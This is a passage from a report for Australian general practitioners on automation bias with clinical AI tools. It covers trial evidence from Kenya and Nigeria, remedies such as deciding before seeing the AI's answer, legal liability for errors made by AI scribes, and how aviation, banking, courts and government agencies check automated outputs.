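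The raters judged the visits only from the notes, and AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write more. By the end, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better records of similar care, especially for history-taking, which showed the largest gain. Two physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI made the underlying model, funded the study, recruited the raters and co-wrote the paper.

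Patients did not report a clear benefit. Among those who answered a follow-up call eight days after the visit, 3.8% in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the call. Patients' reports are also an imperfect guide to quality of care, because those who received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones.

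*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a later randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, was a stronger test of whether patients benefit. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Some of the researchers work for Penda. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinician did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction probably reversed because the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics.

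A panel again rated notes, diagnoses and treatment plans higher in the AI group. Because so few treatments failed, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. The researchers estimated that detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. The trial also began in the same network four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the comparison group may already have learned from AI Consult.

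The Kano study is another reason to be cautious about ratings based on notes. Academic doctors who reviewed the written plans for 59 of its patients clearly preferred the AI-assisted versions, but the physicians who had examined those patients showed no clear preference. Abaluck and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the academics saw more value in the extra care the model recommended. The academics had more training and may have been right, but the on-site physicians knew things about the patients that were not in the notes.

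Both Penda studies used GPT-4o. Newer models might produce larger benefits, but only a trial that measures patients' health can establish that.

### Showing uncertainty

If software displayed a confidence level with each answer, a GP could concentrate on the doubtful ones. This works only if the confidence levels match the software's accuracy. Liu and colleagues report that language models express high confidence whether or not their answers are clinically correct, so a chatbot's "95% certain" rating may be no more reliable than the diagnosis it accompanies.

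Penda's colours indicate the level of concern about the clinician's decision, not the model's confidence, but they show how well such a signal can work. Where the final colour for diagnosis was red, physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits, compared with 35% for yellow and 21% for green. For treatment, the figures were 68%, 54% and 34%. For investigations, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour, so a green rating did not indicate a lower risk of error.

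The colours could help a supervisor decide which records to check first. They are much less suitable for deciding which records to skip, because the raters judged that one in three green-ticked treatment plans contained an error. A vendor that displays colours or confidence scores should be able to supply the same breakdown for its own product.

### Training, warnings and coaching

Warnings take little effort, but they have a poor record. The Australian students in Lyell's experiment knew that alerts could be wrong and still followed most of the false ones. In Pakistan, planted errors misled doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The Kano researchers trained health workers to treat the model's feedback as potentially flawed and to adopt only advice they agreed with. The workers rejected most of the feedback, but they weren't very good at judging which parts to reject.

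Penda had more success with coaching, although its aim was to make clinicians heed the software. Early in the rollout, clinicians often left red alerts unresolved. Penda then appointed respected colleagues at each clinic to promote the tool, discussed real cases in teaching sessions, and told each clinician how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with a red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% among clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3% in the introductory month to 12.7% afterwards.

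Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because Penda also fixed slow software and adjusted the alerts during the introductory month. By the end, the most responsive tenth of clinicians left no visits in red, but the measure is risky because a clinician can achieve this either by giving good care or by following every alert. When Agweyu and colleagues had experts assess 1,000 red alerts in the later trial, the experts judged 4.2% of the recommendations to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. A practice that coaches its doctors should therefore praise justified refusals to follow an alert as well as prompt corrections.

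### Requiring a reason

Requiring clinicians to type a reason before accepting a recommendation should make them slow down and think about it. Indirect evidence suggests that the extra work can also change which option people choose. In Kano, workers had to explain any model error they reported. They reported errors in only 0.5% of encounters, yet 56% of those who answered the question at the end of the study agreed that the model's feedback had contained errors. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the mandatory explanation may have discouraged reporting.

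Many GPs will be familiar with prescribing software that requires a reason for overriding an alert. If rejecting advice takes 20 seconds and accepting it takes one click, a busy doctor has an incentive to accept it. Requiring a reason for acceptance instead would reverse that incentive, but could also lead doctors to reject good advice.

In the later Kenyan trial, the bigger problem seems to have been that clinicians rejected good advice. An expert panel considered 92% of the red alerts it assessed mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 19.5% fully and another 57.3% in part. The panel judged 72% of the clinicians' decisions about the advice to be unjustified. Requiring an extra step before clinicians accepted advice would probably have made matters worse. An extra step makes more sense for a few decisions where accepting wrong advice could do serious harm,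 such as stopping a blood thinner.

### Second readers

A second reviewer helps most when her mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's. Suppose each of two GPs catches 70% of wrong recommendations. If their misses are unrelated, together they will miss only 9%. If the same persuasive suggestions mislead them both, they will still miss 30%. The second GP should therefore see the patient's information before she sees the AI's answer or her colleague's.

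Breast screening provides the best evidence on whether AI can do some of a second reader's work. Sánchez reports that in the Swedish trial, AI-supported reading caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading by two radiologists. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, and AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. However, the trial did not test whether a second human protects the first from bad AI advice. Most of a GP's decisions are also harder to repeat than the reading of a stored image.

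Small practices can't afford two GPs for every consultation, but they could ask a second GP to review a sample of the decisions that the treating GP changed after seeing the AI's advice. The disagreement in Kano suggests that the reviewer should talk to the treating GP as well as read the notes, because a well-written plan may not suit the patient.

### Fewer alerts and more time

Fewer alerts should leave clinicians with more attention for the important ones. Penda's experience supports this, though Penda did not compare alert settings in a trial. In early testing, gaps in the patient's history triggered red alerts too often, so Penda relaxed that rule but still used red alerts for missing vital signs. Clinicians also got stuck in a cycle of pop-ups because acknowledging one alert triggered another check, so Penda removed that trigger.

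Timing mattered too. An early design checked the record when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to retract. A GP would face the same problem if software flagged a prescription after the patient had stood up to leave.

Even useful alerts take time to resolve. In the first Penda study, Korom and colleagues found that the typical consultation lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, with the extra time concentrated in visits where the software ran many checks. An extra 3.4 minutes per patient would add about 71 minutes to the day of a GP who sees 21 patients. In the later trial, however, the typical consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so alerts do not necessarily make consultations much longer.

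None of these studies tested the simplest remedy, giving clinicians fewer patients and more time to review the AI's output. This would be expensive, and a practice that adopted a tool to save time might be reluctant to try it.

### Does regular AI use weaken unaided skill?

All of these remedies rely on a clinician who can recognise a mistake, and regular AI use might erode that ability. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025), an observational study at several centres in Poland. It compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after routine AI use began. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

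Sánchez treats this finding as a signal that needs confirmation, because a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. The doctors might have been busier in the second period, or the patients might have had fewer adenomas to find. If doctors tended to use AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, the colonoscopies done without it would show a lower detection rate. The study does not establish how long any loss of skill would last.

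Even if the whole drop were real, AI could still be worthwhile. In the colonoscopy trial described earlier, AI raised detection by 14.4 percentage points. If doctors gain that much with AI and lose 6 points without it, their overall detection rate rises as long as they use it in more than about 29% of procedures. These figures come from different studies, so the threshold is only a rough guide. The loss would matter most where the software is often unavailable, or where the doctor has to notice something the software missed.

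Penda found some evidence of the opposite effect. The share of visits in which the software's first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI Consult, but stayed between 45% and 50% among those without it. The clinicians with AI Consult seem to have learned to avoid common mistakes before the software flagged them. They may also have learned to write notes that didn't trigger alerts, and nobody tested them with the tool switched off.

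Getting AI feedback after making a decision may be better for clinicians' skills than getting an answer beforehand, because they still have to do the reasoning. That would explain why Penda's clinicians appeared to improve, but no study has compared the long-term effects of the two approaches on GPs.

Trainees face a different risk, which Liu and colleagues call "never-skilling". They may fail to develop a skill because AI has always done the work. For example, a student who asks a chatbot for the causes of breathlessness may never learn to tell heart disease from lung disease herself. Their review cites research linking frequent AI use with weaker critical thinking, particularly among early-career trainees, but the correlation doesn't establish which came first. The review also describes a teaching framework in which trainees explain their reasoning before they see the AI's recommendation.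 A GP supervisor could adopt this immediately and would learn what the trainee knows, even if it didn't reduce automation bias.

### What a small practice can adopt

A practice can change its own habits, but the design of the software is up to the maker.

| Remedy | Who has to act | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Decide before seeing the AI's answer | GP, with help from software that hides its answer | Real patients in Kano, although the plans did not affect their care |
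| Show explanations | Software maker | Written cases and image-reading experiments |
| Use software to check the clinician's decision | Software maker and practice | Ordinary care in Kenya |
| Show uncertainty | Software maker | Only indirect evidence, from Penda's colours |
| Train and warn clinicians | Practice | Mostly simulated cases, plus training in Kano |
| Coach clinicians using their own results | Practice, with data from the software maker | Ordinary care in Kenya, alongside other changes |
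| Require a reason for acceptance | Software maker, or practice policy | Only indirect evidence, from Kano |
| Add a second reader | Practice | Breast screening, with AI doing part of the work |
| Reduce alerts | Software maker, with feedback from GPs | Adjusted in Kenyan clinics without a comparison |

The easiest first step is for the GP to type a provisional diagnosis and plan before she opens the AI panel. The practice can ask the vendor to keep suggestions hidden until she has done so. If the software records her first and final decisions, the practice can review 20 cases in which she changed her mind and count how many changes were improvements and how many were mistakes. A practice that finds nearly as many mistakes as improvements should turn the suggestions off for that task.

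## Who is responsible when a reviewed output causes harm?

When a GP approves a wrong AI output and it harms a patient, regulators and courts will look first at the GP. The practice and the maker may share the blame, but their share is less settled, and makers usually try to use their contracts to pass theirs back. There appears to be no published Australian court or disciplinary decision about a clinician's reliance on AI, so lawyers have to apply older rules. Such disputes may already have arisen, because claims that settle and complaints that end without a hearing seldom leave a public record.

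### One wrong dose, five sets of questions

In an invented case, a specialist prescribes a 70-year-old woman 10 mg of methotrexate once a week for rheumatoid arthritis. She mentions the drug to her GP during a visit about a cough, and the AI scribe writes "methotrexate 10 mg daily". The GP signs the note. A month later the patient runs out of tablets, and a second GP at the practice writes a prescription from that note. She takes seven times her intended dose and ends up in hospital with a dangerously low blood count.

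| Who looks into it | Main question | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Ahpra and the Medical Board | Did each doctor meet the code of conduct? | A caution, conditions on registration or referral to a tribunal |
| A court hearing a negligence claim | Did someone fail to take reasonable care, and did that cause the injury? | Compensation for the patient |
| The accrediting agency | Does the practice have the processes that the Standards require? | Corrective work, or loss of accreditation |
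| The TGA | Is the scribe a medical device, and has its supplier followed the rules? | Action against the supplier |
| The maker, relying on its contract | Did the GP or practice agree to bear the loss? | A demand that they repay the maker |

The TGA might have little role here, because transcription is an administrative function, and assessors are not yet applying the AI criterion. The patient's complaint would therefore go mainly to Ahpra and the courts.

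Neither GP could avoid responsibility by telling Ahpra that the software had made the mistake. McDonald (2026) explains in *Lost in ‘transcription’*, an article for the indemnity insurer MDA National, that a scribe's note counts as reviewed and approved once it enters the record, even if the clinician has not checked it. The Health Professional Councils Authority tells doctors in New South Wales that "you, and only you, are responsible for your records".

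A doctor can also face a complaint after treating the patient correctly. In McDonald's teaching case, a doctor diagnoses a likely blood clot in a woman's leg after knee surgery and starts the right treatment. The scribe's note lists the doctor's examination findings, including a calf 3.5 cm larger than the other, as things the patient reported. Nobody has recorded her consent to the scribe. When she complains to Ahpra, the doctor has to defend the care with an inaccurate and incomplete record.

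The second GP in the methotrexate case may also be responsible. Doctors rarely prescribe methotrexate daily for arthritis, so the dose should have prompted her to open the specialist's letter or phone the pharmacy.

### What a negligence court would ask

Every Australian state has legislation that protects a professional who acted in a way that peers widely accepted, at the time, as competent practice. The peers don't all have to agree, and two conflicting practices can both qualify. Pakchung, Smith and Hughes (2019) write in *The role of clinical guidelines in establishing competent professional practice* that a court can still reject a peer opinion it considers irrational or, in Victoria and Western Australia, unreasonable. *Bolam in Australia* (2010) explains that the two territories use judge-made common law instead.

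The newness of AI scribes complicates this defence. The Australian Lawyers Alliance's *AI in healthcare* (2025), by a lawyer who acts for patients, calls the defence "tricky" while best practice is still emerging. But a defendant may not need to show that an established practice already existed. *The standard of care test revisited* (Stewart and Kim, 2023) says the 2022 decision in *Dean v Pope* settled a long dispute on this point in New South Wales. A Queensland judge has since followed that decision. The Australian Health Law Bulletin's *Filmalter v Swenson* (2025) reports that he considered how a knowledgeable and experienced practitioner would have assessed the circumstances. GPs could therefore give evidence about sensible use of a scribe even though the profession has used scribes for only a few years.

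Suppose the first GP signed the note without reading it. She would need respected GPs to testify that this was competent practice, despite uniform advice to the contrary from Ahpra, the Commission, the RACGP and the insurers. Evidence that many of her colleagues also skim their notes might not be a sufficient defence, because doctors can commonly take a shortcut that they don't consider competent practice.

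If she read the note and missed the word "daily", she has a better case. The guidance doesn't set a method for reading a draft, and experiments show that careful doctors overlook errors. Her expert could reasonably say that competent GPs sometimes miss a word. The patient's expert would reply that a competent GP reads the dose of a high-risk drug twice.

Pakchung and colleagues describe two cases that show how much weight courts give to published guidance. In one, *Ellis*, a GP obstetrician tried to deliver a baby by vacuum extraction on the ward instead of in an operating theatre, and did not stop after the third pull. Guidelines from two colleges and a hospital advised otherwise. The court accepted the guidelines as evidence of competent practice and found him negligent.

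In *Gould*, an eight-year-old boy lost his thumb to gangrene after hospital staff gave him the antibiotics that the national guidelines supported for his injury. The trial judge thought the staff should have added another drug and called the opinion of the hospital's experts irrational. The appeal court overturned this finding because preferring one expert's view does not make the other irrational, and the staff had followed a widely accepted practice.

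Guidance is therefore persuasive but not decisive, and a court must be satisfied that clinicians accept and use it. A GP who reviewed her draft at nine in the evening might have to explain why she ignored the Commission's preference for checking during or just after the consultation. Pakchung and colleagues advise GPs who depart from a treatment guideline to record why. The software's suggestion would be a poor reason unless the GP could explain why it suited the patient.

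Courts also weigh the risk of harm against the trouble of preventing it. In *Filmalter*, a GP prescribed an antibiotic for a probable urinary infection to a patient who had reacted to a different antibiotic in South Africa. The patient argued that the GP should first have identified the earlier drug. The hospital's records would have taken about two weeks to arrive, and the infection could have become fatal in that time. The judge found no negligence. In the methotrexate case, the same comparison weighs against the GPs, because either could have checked the dose within minutes and the error could have killed the patient.

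The Australian Health Law Bulletin notes that the peer defence does not cover a failure to warn a patient about a risk. If the second GP never told the woman that daily methotrexate was dangerous, the defence would not apply to that part of the claim. The patient must also prove that the error caused her injury. The first GP might blame the second for prescribing from an implausible note, but a court could hold both responsible and divide the cost of compensation between them.

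A recording could settle what the patient said. The Australian Lawyers Alliance points out that transcripts can help either side, and according to a commentary on Mondaq, scribes are likely to make doctors less reliant on describing their "usual practice" in court. Here the recording would prove that the scribe was wrong, but also that the GP had heard "once a week". If the vendor had deleted it, it might be impossible to tell whether the software made a transcription error or the patient misspoke.

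### What insurers advise, and what they may not cover

Avant, which says it covers more than half of Australia's doctors, advises members to check and correct every AI-drafted note before finalising it. In Avant's *AI scribes in practice*, adviser Dr Vicky Phan encourages doctors to use the time a scribe saves for lunch or going home on time, not for extra patients. Avant's *AI scribes* recommends that practices appoint someone to monitor the tool and make sure staff have installed its updates. It also suggests asking the vendor whether the practice could later find out how the software worked on a particular date, in case of a claim.

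A GP should speak to her insurer before using an AI tool. Mony and Menon (2024), in *AHPRA issues guidance on using Artificial Intelligence*, warn that a policy may set conditions on the use of AI. A doctor who breaches a condition could have trouble claiming.

The maker's contract creates another gap. A disclaimer only denies the maker's responsibility for harm, but under an indemnity clause the customer promises to reimburse the maker for certain losses. Avant's February 2025 position paper, *Artificial intelligence in healthcare and medico-legal risk*, warns that professional indemnity policies typically exclude product liability and liability that a doctor takes on by contract.

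Suppose a court awards the woman $900,000 and holds the maker responsible for a third of it. If the first GP accepted a broad indemnity clause, the maker could demand its $300,000 from that GP, whose insurance might not cover it. If the practice signed the contract, the maker would demand the money from the practice. A court might refuse to enforce the clause, since Australian law restricts unfair terms in standard contracts with small businesses, but the GP would also have to pay the legal costs of arguing this. Avant recommends that doctors seek advice before they agree to such terms.

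In *But AI told me so*, Marjot, an emergency physician and board member of the insurer Avant, reviewed the public terms of widely used AI tools that answer clinical questions. He found "absolute disclaimers of clinical liability" throughout. In its comment on the article, Avant says that once a doctor accepts an AI recommendation, the advice is the doctor's own.

### Is the GP a "moral crumple zone"?

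The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the person nearest to an automated system who takes the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over how it behaved. Blaming that person protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

Marjot makes much the same objection about clinical chatbots without using the term. In his example, a junior doctor on a ward at 11pm asks an AI tool how to replace a patient's potassium through a drip. The answer is detailed and referenced, but the dose is for intensive care, where staff monitor patients closely. The doctor follows it. If the patient comes to harm, the maker can reply that the doctor should have read the sources, even though the tool's selling point was that the doctor wouldn't have to.

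Suppliers' marketing adds to the imbalance. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Departmental AI scribe use* (2026), some suppliers tell health professionals that a scribe can raise revenue by 30% with no extra hours or consultations. A GP who bills more based on an AI-drafted note would have to justify those claims to Medicare herself.

The reply to this objection is that only the clinician knows the patient and can refuse to act on the output. The Health Professional Councils Authority points out that a scribe misses the subtleties of a long relationship between doctor and patient. In the methotrexate case, the first GP heard the correct dose, and the second could have refused to write the prescription. Personal responsibility also gives both GPs a strong reason to read the output carefully.

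That reply justifies holding a GP responsible for errors she could reasonably have caught. It is much weaker when the fault lies in training data she has never seen, or when an update has changed the product overnight. Negligence law partly allows for this, because liability depends on whether she took reasonable care, not merely on whether the output was wrong. But if a careful GP is not liable, and the patient cannot prove a case against the maker, the patient may receive no compensation.

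Avant wants the government to ban developers from passing on responsibility for harm caused by their product's design or function when they could have reduced the risk. It also wants developers to carry insurance and keep historical data for a minimum period, and overseas developers to have a base or other connection in Australia. Avant has a financial interest in these proposals because developers would pay some claims that doctors' insurers might otherwise have to pay. The proposals are still sensible. A developer can test how often its scribe confuses "weekly" with "daily" across thousands of notes, whereas a GP sees only her own.

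Practices can prevent some errors too. Mondaq's commentary on scribes lists outdated software and inadequate training for employed doctors among possible legal problems. If a practice bought the scribe, skipped the training and booked patients so tightly that nobody had time to read a draft, there is a good argument that it should share the liability, although this would not excuse the GP who signed the note unread.

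Overseas law may provide some examples. A 2026 legal commentary on Mondaq says that Britain's Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors, wants manufacturers to share liability, and that Britain's National Health Service reportedly faces its first negligence claims involving AI. It adds that European Union legal changes due in December 2026 appear to make it much easier for a court to find an AI tool defective.

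### What the federal review found

The 2024–25 federal Budget provided $39.9 million over five years for work on safe and responsible AI, including a review of health care law. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing reported the results in *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025). It concluded that its own legislation could largely accommodate AI and needed only minor and technical amendments. For example, some offences cover only the disclosure of information to or by a "person", so an AI model might provide a way around them.

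The review did not resolve who should pay for harm. The department acknowledged that liability worried health professionals and insurers, but considered medicolegal questions outside its scope and said it was discussing professional responsibility with Ahpra. It found that patients already had ways to seek redress, although faults involving AI could be hard to detect and the law hard to enforce. It suggested that economy-wide "guardrails", or mandatory safety duties, could cover products outside the TGA's rules, including scribes.

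The department received 69 formal written submissions. 88% of responses said there should always be a "human in the loop", and 93% said people should report AI errors. Many added that the human's involvement had to be meaningful. The review also found a need for national leadership, trustworthy information, and guidance on validating AI tools and monitoring their accuracy.

The government has acted on some of this. The Commission's guide for clinicians followed in August 2025, and the TGA has reviewed scribes. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing says on its *Artificial intelligence (AI) in health care* page that it is now aligning its work with the National AI Plan. That plan, released in December 2025, relies mainly on existing laws and did not adopt the proposed mandatory guardrails. There is no sign yet of legislation to divide liability between doctors, practices and makers,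 so that is left to the courts, case by case.

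## How do other sectors check automated outputs before acting on them?

Regulators certify an airliner's automated systems before passengers fly on it. Large banks usually ask people who did not build a model to test it, and a lawyer can look up a chatbot's citation in a free public database. A GP checking an AI scribe's note usually has no independent test results or second reviewer, and there is no public record of what the patient said. Government agencies offer fewer practices worth copying. Twice in about a decade, Australian agencies have automated decisions about people's payments or care without adequate human review.

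| Setting | Who tests the system, apart from its maker | Who reviews an output | Time for review | Record of the review | Where failures go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Aviation regulator | Two pilots | Minutes before take-off, sometimes seconds in flight | Cockpit recorders capture much of it | National investigator, with some protection for people who report |
| Large banks | Separate validation staff or consultants | Varies; staff may never see routine outputs | Long for a model, often little for one output | Validation documents | Managers, the board and the regulator |
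| Courts | Usually nobody | The lawyer, then possibly the opponent and the judge | Until the filing deadline | No routine log, but the lawyer must be able to explain the check | The judge, who can refer the lawyer to a regulator |
| Aged care assessment | An independent review is due in 2027 | An assessor who cannot change the result | Irrelevant without power to change it | Depends on a later request for review | Internal review or the Ombudsman |
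| General practice, using a scribe | Often nobody | One GP | Part of a 20-minute consultation | The GP's name on the saved note | The practice and the vendor, or the TGA if the scribe is a device |

### Aviation

Much of the early research on automation bias concerned pilots. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka used the term for errors pilots made in cockpit experiments when they relied on a computer's advice instead of checking their other instruments. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed that work in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, alongside research on complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too loosely. They found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention. A GP's attention is similarly divided when listening to a patient, typing a prescription and glancing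 at a draft note.

They also concluded that both problems affect experts as well as novices, and that automation bias can affect teams. A second person in the cockpit is therefore not enough by itself, and airlines have other safeguards beyond the crew.

The first check is certification, which requires the maker of a large airliner to show that any failure likely to cause a catastrophe is extremely improbable. Regulators usually interpret this as no more than about once in a billion flight hours. No Australian text sets even a roughly comparable limit on how often an AI scribe may get doses wrong. Certification can still fail if the regulator relies too heavily on the maker. Boeing employees did much of the American certification work on the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf. The plane's flight-control software could repeatedly push the nose down in response to one faulty sensor, and two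 crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

In the cockpit, one pilot flies while the other monitors, and they call out and confirm changes to the automation. This cross-checking works best when the second pilot goes back to the original information. In March 2009 the crew of an Emirates flight leaving Melbourne calculated their take-off settings from a weight that was 100 tonnes too low because someone had entered one wrong digit, and later checks missed the error. The aircraft struck its tail and ran past the end of the runway before climbing away. The crew were trained and had a written procedure, so a GP checking a draft alone can also miss a wrong dose, such as "10 mg daily".

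Airline pilots also practise emergencies in a simulator, including loss of the automation, typically every six months. An instructor can fail an instrument without warning and see whether the crew notices. Parasuraman and Manzey found that simple practice does not overcome complacency, so the training probably helps by keeping manual skills fresh and showing pilots what a failure looks like. GPs who use AI usually see what a failure looks like only if they happen to catch one.

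The Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigates accidents to prevent similar ones, without assigning blame, and runs a confidential reporting scheme. A pilot who promptly reports her own unintentional breach can often avoid a penalty, and the law restricts the use of cockpit voice recordings against crew members. Recordings of consultations generally have no comparable protection, so a recording that a GP keeps to help find errors may also be used as evidence against her.

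### Banking

Banks use models to turn data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. The best-known guidance on testing these models is SR 11-7, which American regulators issued in 2011. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) explains that the regulators expected validation to come mainly from staff who neither built nor used the model and had no stake in whether it passed. Banks were to keep an inventory of their models, compare predictions with real outcomes and review each model at least once a year. If results consistently fell outside limits set in advance, the bank was to adjust or rebuild the model.

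The regulators called the guiding principle "effective challenge". People reviewing a model need the competence to find its faults, a reason to look for them and enough influence to get them fixed. Influence matters because a junior employee may see what is wrong with a model and still be unable to stop her manager using it.

American regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, lists the documents the OCC withdrew. The new guidance is looser. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* lets the timing of validation depend on the model and sets no annual minimum. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

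The guidance that replaced SR 11-7 also excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks with some independence, because both are new and changing quickly. Banks must work out their own controls for these tools until the regulators decide what to do, and the OCC says a request for information is coming. Advice to manage a clinic's scribe "like a bank under SR 11-7" therefore relies on withdrawn guidance, and the replacement doesn't cover the technology in most scribes.

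The principles are still useful for buyers of software. A bank may never see a vendor's code or training data, but the Federal Reserve considers it important that the bank or an outsider validates the product. If a bank has to use a model before validation is complete, it should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The Federal Reserve also wants banks to assess models together, because they can share data or depend on one another. In the perindopril example, decision support depended on the scribe's output and relied on a line that the scribe had got wrong.

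The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises banks, insurers and superannuation funds. After examining AI use at a selection of large institutions in late 2025, APRA (2026) reported in an April letter to industry that boards relied too much on vendors' presentations and summaries. Few institutions had continuous validation or monitoring that could promptly detect drift or bias, and many risk and audit teams lacked the skills to assess AI. Some institutions depended on one supplier for several AI uses, and few had tested a way to switch suppliers.

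These organisations are much larger than a general practice, and they have risk departments and a regulator watching them. Their difficulties suggest that copying a bank's policy would not be enough for a practice to manage AI well.

APRA now expects institutions to keep an inventory of their AI tools and uses, involve humans in high-risk decisions, and monitor each use in proportion to how critical it is. Institutions also need a credible fallback where AI supports a critical operation. APRA found that their existing contracts seldom had specific terms on audits, updates or incidents, and it looks for contracts that let them understand model updates and performance problems. These expectations are based on existing standards, and APRA said it was not proposing additional requirements at this stage.

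APRA considers one-off and sample-based checks poorly suited to models that change or degrade over time. Practices are often advised to do this kind of check, such as an audit of 60 scribe notes before purchase.

### Courts

Australian courts have an advantage over doctors in dealing with generative AI, because much of what lawyers ask chatbots for is on the public record. Anyone can check whether a judgment exists.

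The Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (2026) applies to everyone who appears before the court or files documents there, with or without a lawyer. If someone has used generative AI to prepare a document, the court expects the person responsible to have confirmed that each legal authority exists and supports the point made. They must also confirm that chronologies are accurate and that the evidence cited exists. The court also warns that a chatbot, if asked, may confirm that wrong information is accurate.

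The Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia's *FCFCOA Practice Direction*, issued in May 2026, is more exact about the check. A person who uses generative AI must:

- confirm that every case, statute, textbook or article exists and stands for the principle claimed
- check that quotations are accurate
- make sure the law is current and relevant to Australia
- fact-check and proofread the text without relying only on generative AI to do so.

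The court recommends sources for this, including the free legal database AustLII. It warns people not to assume that a tool is reliable because they paid for it, and it will not accept a poor understanding of AI as an excuse.

A 2025 migration case, *JNE24 v Minister for Immigration and Citizenship*, shows why the last item on that list matters. A lawyer in Western Australia used one AI tool to find authorities and another to validate his submissions. The submissions still cited cases that did not exist. The judge ordered him to pay more than $8,000 in costs and referred him to the profession's regulator. In Victoria, a solicitor gave a family court judge a list of invented cases that his legal software had produced. In August 2025 the state regulator barred him from running his own practice or handling clients' trust money, and required him to work under supervision for two years.

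Neither the Federal Court nor the Federal Circuit and Family Court requires a routine record of how AI output was checked. In the Federal Circuit and Family Court, people other than expert witnesses need not volunteer that they used generative AI, but the person responsible should be able to explain, if asked, which tool was used and how the output was checked and supervised. The Federal Court requires disclosure in some cases, such as when AI summarised information on which a witness relies. Rules also differ between states. CAUL OER Collective's *Ethical and Professional Responsibility Considerations*, part of an open textbook, lists separate documents for New South Wales, Victoria and Queensland, and quotes a rule against putting any part of a draft judgment into a generative AI program.

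Courts' written rules on recording a review are no stricter than those of Australian health bodies, but courts specify what the review must involve, so a lawyer who skims a submission has clearly not complied. The health bodies do not specify this, so a GP who skims a note can still claim to have reviewed it.

Lawyers also have readers who want to find their mistakes. An opponent has good reason to look up a suspicious case, and a judge's staff may do so anyway. A GP's note might have no critical reader until the patient is harmed. Public records help less with subtler errors. A quick search can confirm that a judgment exists, but someone has to read it to discover that it was cited for the wrong principle.

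### Government

Robodebt was an automated scheme that the Australian Government used from the mid-2010s to recover supposed welfare overpayments. Its central method was to average a person's annual income from tax records into fortnightly amounts and compare these with what the person had reported each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and received benefits in the second half. Her income averaged $1,000 over the year's 26 fortnights. The method treated her as having earned $1,000 in each fortnight on benefits, when she had earned nothing, so it could create a debt even though she had reported her income correctly.

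Before Robodebt, staff often checked a mismatch with the employer before raising a debt. The scheme put most of that work on the recipients, who had to find old payslips to disprove the calculation. A royal commission later found the scheme unlawful. According to Santow and Sacher (2026), it affected half a million people, and addressing the injustice cost taxpayers about $2 billion.

Human review would have caught many individual errors, but it would not have fixed the scheme, because a reviewer instructed to accept averaged income would have approved the same wrong debts. The method needed validation before launch to establish whether it was lawful and whether it worked for people with irregular earnings.

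The fault is different in aged care, where assessors have had to use the Integrated Assessment Tool since November 2025 and cannot override its result, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported in July 2026. The assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers in the tool. A rules-based algorithm then sorts the person into a funding level, according to *Aged Care Single Assessment System* from ANAO, the national auditor. By July 2026, the health department had received 834 requests for internal review.

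The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a report on the tool on 26 October 2026. He found its implementation "unreasonable" and recommended changing the law so that assessors could override mistakes, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. One family complained that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a ten-to-eleven-month wait. But as Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* points out, the Ombudsman did not measure whether the algorithm's results were clinically sound. His report is therefore only weak evidence of how often the tool is wrong, though it is strong evidence that the process was badly designed.

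The government plans a new review route for exceptional circumstances, expected in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Reviewing decisions afterwards would help some people, but it is slower and less reliable than letting an assessor correct errors beforehand. Yesil's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) reports that a Senate committee has since called for an immediate change to the law.

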